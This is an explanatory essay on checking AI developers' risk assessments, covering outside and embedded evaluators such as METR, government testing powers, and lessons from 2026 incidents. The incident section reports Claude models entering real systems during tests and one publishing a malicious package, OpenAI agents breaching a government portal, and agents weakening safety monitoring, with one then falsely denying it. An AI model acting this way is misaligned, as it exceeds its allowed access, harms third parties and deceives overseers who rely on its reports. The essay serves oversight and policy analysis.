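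A government could use the same method for AI. Suppose it accepted no more than one AI catastrophe in 1,000 years, and ten developers each had five scenarios that could lead to one. If the limit were split equally, each scenario could have at most a one in 50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. No developer could work this out alone, because its share depends on how many others are adding to the total. A public limit would also stop developers from excusing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models.

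Regulators would find it much harder to check whether an AI developer had met such a limit. Aircraft engineers can't prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing either, but they can analyse known parts, add backups and learn from millions of flights. AI models have no comparable list of parts that can fail, and a new model may behave differently from the last. Regulators who enforced a very low limit strictly could therefore block every advanced model, including safe ones, while those who enforced it loosely would in effect be approving the developers' own judgement.

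Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. A legislature could start by setting an acceptable level of risk and requiring developers to argue that their risk is below it, giving ranges and stating their assumptions. An independent body would then judge the argument, and a developer that failed to convince it would have to add safeguards or delay release.

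## Checking the assessment from outside and after release

An independent body can judge a developer's argument only if it can see the evidence behind it. A developer that rates its model's risk as "low" may have skipped a test, misread a result or relied on a safeguard that was switched off, and its published report could look the same in each case. Outsiders can catch such mistakes by examining the model and the company's records, or by comparing the assessment with what happens after the model is released.

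### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator needs two versions of the model, the finished product for testing its safeguards and one with as few safeguards as possible for testing its abilities. The second version should be close to the final model. The UK's AISI first tested an early copy of Claude Mythos Preview that was substantially weaker than the finished model, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. Anyone who relied on the first results would have underestimated the model.

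Outside assessors need a company's internal records as much as they need access to its model. These records include unpublished test results, incident logs, and the dates when staff began using each new model. An assessor who can only send prompts to a model can't find out whether the company's filters are running for every group of users.

Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as a normal period for testing most risks. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. If a long task takes two days to run and one day to check, 10 days are enough for three rounds and 20 are enough for six. An evaluator with 10 days who discovers after the first round that the software was set up wrongly has only two rounds left. METR's shorter period doesn't mean that Anthropic broke the Code, because METR was only one of its evaluators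 and the Code doesn't set one period for every test.

A short review can fail to answer the question it was meant to answer. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were too easy to set one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and limited information from Anthropic.

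Finally, evaluators need the freedom to publish what they find, including how little they saw. When METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 5.5, it said it had not checked whether Anthropic complied with any threshold or whether the model had particular alignment properties. Without that statement, a reader who saw METR's name in Anthropic's report could easily have assumed METR had checked both.

The Code requires outside evaluation before release, with two exemptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through this process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exemption saves work on minor updates, but it depends on the developer's own judgement that the new model is no more dangerous.

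### What deeper access changed

In autumn 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results of the longer study.

| | Review of Mythos 5.2 | Assessment of Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|
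| Question | How good is this model at AI research? | How much is AI speeding up the company's progress? |
| Evidence | Tests through a programming interface, a questionnaire and an interview | Unreleased models' scores, training and computing records, staff data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's control over the text | It could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final version | It could remove non-public information, and METR could say that it had done so |
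| Main finding | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably unable to automate AI research fully | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |

METR (2026) based the first finding mainly on one research task and on what Anthropic told it. The longer study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

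The main benefit of the extra access was that METR could see models the public could not. With only the released models, progress at Anthropic could look like a single jump when the Mythos models appeared. The blogger behind thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the unreleased models make this hard to believe. Including them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

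Internal records also helped METR look for the cause of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power. METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up was much more tentative.

Access to records also protected METR from a misleading figure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Researchers who set up experiments faster still have to wait for training runs, and many of their ideas will fail.

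METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in private, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

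The difference matters because a doubled pace is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's main benchmark estimate had a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 times, so the data could not show whether the company's pace had doubled. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

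Even with the extra access, METR worked from records and interviews in the longer study and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public text, saying that it could help competitors. The public text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies earlier in the year, omitted almost nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement much more than readers of the pilot study do.

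The assessment also did not change Anthropic's decision. METR could give the public a reason to doubt that decision but had no power to reverse it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes this judgment, although he tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment.

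### Evaluators who work inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to other organisations.

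OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

A small team with inside access can find problems that the company has missed. In October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic and had also found new weaknesses.

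Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that such arrangements are still not a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

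METR's record partly resolves this concern. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, though it gets free use of the models, and it has raised commitments of about $71 million. There is also little sign that friendships have kept it quiet. It has published unwelcome conclusions, including its finding in May that Anthropic's argument about automated research was inadequate.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, who works for an authority that can give the bank orders. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill has to consider how the company might react to a harsh report, even if nobody threatens it.

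The same few evaluators also work with many organizations. METR has run pilot assessments with five AI companies, works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This spreads scarce expertise, but a blind spot in METR's methods could affect several checks at once. Having Apollo Research test the same claims by a different method would be more informative than having METR test them twice.

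Inside access also creates a security risk, because evaluators become a target for anyone who wants a company's secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### What governments can do

The EU has the broadest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. A company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

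Using those powers requires skilled staff. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and change its hiring rules. They also wanted a protected channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only source of evidence a company left out of its report.

In the United States, an executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release (about 21 business days, close to the Code's normal period). The order says it does not create a licensing system. But on June 12, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government issued an export-control directive, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records. Access returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions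 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice. Developers may be less willing to refuse a voluntary test if the same government can stop their sales.

California relies more on information from developers than on testing. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This gives the state some information about models that haven't been released to the public, but it still depends on developers to notice problems and describe them honestly.

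The UK's AISI has no regulation to enforce and tests models by agreement with their developers. Its strength is its expertise, as it pays far more than most government bodies and has hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did with the Kimi models.

### Whether government testing should be mandatory

The best argument for mandatory testing is that developers can currently decide who examines their models and which evidence the public sees. A government could require access, read what companies remove from public reports and keep it secret. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about METR's assessment and suggests that the US Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A rule for all developers would also remove some of the commercial disadvantage of caution. If every developer had to allow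 20 business days, none would fall behind a rival by doing so.

Opponents can reply that governments would be enforcing tests that prove less than the public thinks. A test may find no danger because the prompts were weak or the model recognised that it was being tested, yet an official pass would look like a guarantee. Access to a model also does not help much without skill. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

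Politics could also distort the decisions. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes the US Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fighting over who should supervise leading models. Such a dispute could delay a useful product for months, during which the company would lose sales and hospitals and security teams would have to wait.

Testing before release would also come too late for some risks. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model can cause harm through a company's own use of it or through theft.

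These objections are stronger against requiring models to pass a test than against requiring developers to give the government access. Nobody has a test that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones, so a law that made release depend on one score would often block safe models or allow dangerous ones. A law that let qualified government staff see the models, the records and the unredacted reports would not depend on such a test. The staff could still recommend a delay, and a court or minister could require them to justify it with more than a score.

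### What the 2026 incidents revealed

After an incident, outsiders can compare the assessment with what the model did. Three groups of events in 2026 exposed different kinds of error.

**Claude models in real systems.** Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real.

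In June, Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". Much of the worry about tests had been that a model might recognise one and behave well because of it, but here the models behaved recklessly because they believed they were being tested. The assessment had also relied on test environments being sealed, which depends on the company's computers rather than on the model.

These failures may have been rare. If all four cases came from the 141,006 test runs with accidental internet access, the rate was about one in 35,000, and a tester who did 1,000 runs would have had a 3% chance of seeing a failure.

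Anthropic later raised its rating to "low". It also resumed outside cybersecurity tests with new security requirements for the evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The report on Mythos 5.2 includes a test of whether the model will publish harmful material in public software repositories. That test should catch a repeat of the known failure, but the general tendency to dismiss evidence of real harm could appear in many other ways.

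By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, mostly from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

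METR had already studied this type of risk in its February and March pilot, which looked specifically at agents that might go out of control inside AI companies and included OpenAI. But OpenAI's main thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a model can stay below all of them and still tend to exceed its instructions. Some of the agents could also reach the monitoring meant to catch them. METR now recommends that companies protect monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

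Outsiders have looked at OpenAI more closely since then. METR investigated the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and the embedded assessors arrived in November. METR has also set out questions that investigators should answer after such an incident and the access they would need. Agreeing on this access in advance would help, because logs can be lost while lawyers negotiate it.

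An eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters left 133 million contractor chats unfiltered, or about 400,000 a day. The gap led Anthropic to revise a February verdict. If one in ten million of those chats had included a request for serious help with a weapon, the filters would have missed about 13 requests.

A simple daily check would have revealed the gap within a day instead of eleven months. Staff could send a harmless dummy request through every channel, choosing one the filter should always block, and see whether any channel lets it through. A harder biology test would not have revealed the gap, and neither would a better attack on the filters, because testers would normally attack a product whose filters were on. An outside evaluator can ask for the results of such daily checks without seeing anything that would help an attacker.

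### What incident counts can show

OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four don't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous. The companies used different definitions, and a company that looks harder finds more incidents. For example, if one company detects half of its incidents and reports 19, it had about 38. If another detects 5% and reports four, it had about 80.

An assessor also needs to know how much the agents were used. Ten incidents in a million hours of work is a worse record than 20 in ten million. Even with perfect detection and constant use, small counts vary by chance. A rise from four incidents one year to nine the next could be chance. If the underlying rate were unchanged, nine or more of those 13 incidents would fall in the second year about 13% of the time.

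Incidents are more useful as evidence about the steps in a risk scenario. Suppose a catastrophe requires three barriers to fail, and an assessor gives each a 1% chance of failing during a task. If the failures are independent, the combined chance is one in a million. An incident in which nobody is hurt then shows that one wrong setting can disable the first two barriers together, and records show that this setting is wrong in one task in 1,000. The combined chance is now at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

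By comparison, the lack of a catastrophe so far proves little. Four years without one would be reasonably consistent with an annual chance of up to about 53%, by the same calculation as for clean test results. The actual chance may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that. The earlier years are also less relevant to today's risk, because agents now have abilities and permissions that the chatbots of 2022 lacked.

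### When to repeat the assessment

Under the Code, companies should run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose in advance. These points can depend on time, the amount of training, the number of users or the tools the model can access. Companies must also monitor the model after release and widen the assessment if the results warrant it. The table lists suggested triggers and the work each should prompt.

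| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version, new instructions or new tools | Tests of the complete product, starting with the highest-risk cases |
| A safeguard that was off, or that someone got past | Every estimate that gave credit to that safeguard |
| A method that gets more out of the same model | Capability tests that had clean results |
| Many more users, or use in a critical service | Estimates of reach and severity |
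| A serious incident or near miss, including at another developer | The affected scenario, and the estimate of how likely tests are to catch the problem |
| Six months with none of these | A short check of the main assumptions |

Companies should decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment. A developer that waits for an incident to decide whether it is serious enough will be under pressure to say no. The triggers also have to cover internal use, since staff may work with a new model for months before its release. Once an open-weight model is released, a new assessment can only be used to warn users and guide the next release.

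Companies also have to decide which incidents to report. California's law might not have required Anthropic to report its four cases, because nobody died and the company found no deception. The OpenAI agent that denied weakening its monitoring is closer to what the law counts as a model deceiving its developer, but the law also requires that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. If companies don't have to report near misses, a regulator may not learn about a weakness until it contributes to a disaster.

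### Why a shared error may never become one incident

In all of these incidents, a model entered a system it should not have entered, and somebody could find the logs. The hospital case has no single event that stands out, because each of the 200 deaths looks like a known complication of a blood thinner.

Information has to pass through several organisations before the developer can report anything. Suppose doctors suspect the prescribing tool in 10% of the deaths. The hospital reports half of those suspicions to its vendor, the vendor passes half of the reports to the developer, and the developer traces half of those to its model. The chance that the developer connects any one death to its model is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%. Of 200 deaths, it would connect two or three on average, and there is an 8% chance that it would connect none.

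Those two or three reports might come from different vendors, months apart, and describe the error in different words. The developer could reasonably treat each as a separate fault in somebody else's product. The Code's introduction describes part of this problem, warning that information about a serious incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident.

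A regulator could shorten the chain by having hospitals report suspected AI errors to it directly. With the same invented figures, it would receive about ten reports instead of two or three. Each report would need to name the underlying model and its version, which the hospital may have to get from the vendor. If all ten described excessive doses and came from five products that had received the same update, the regulator would have strong reason to suspect a common cause.
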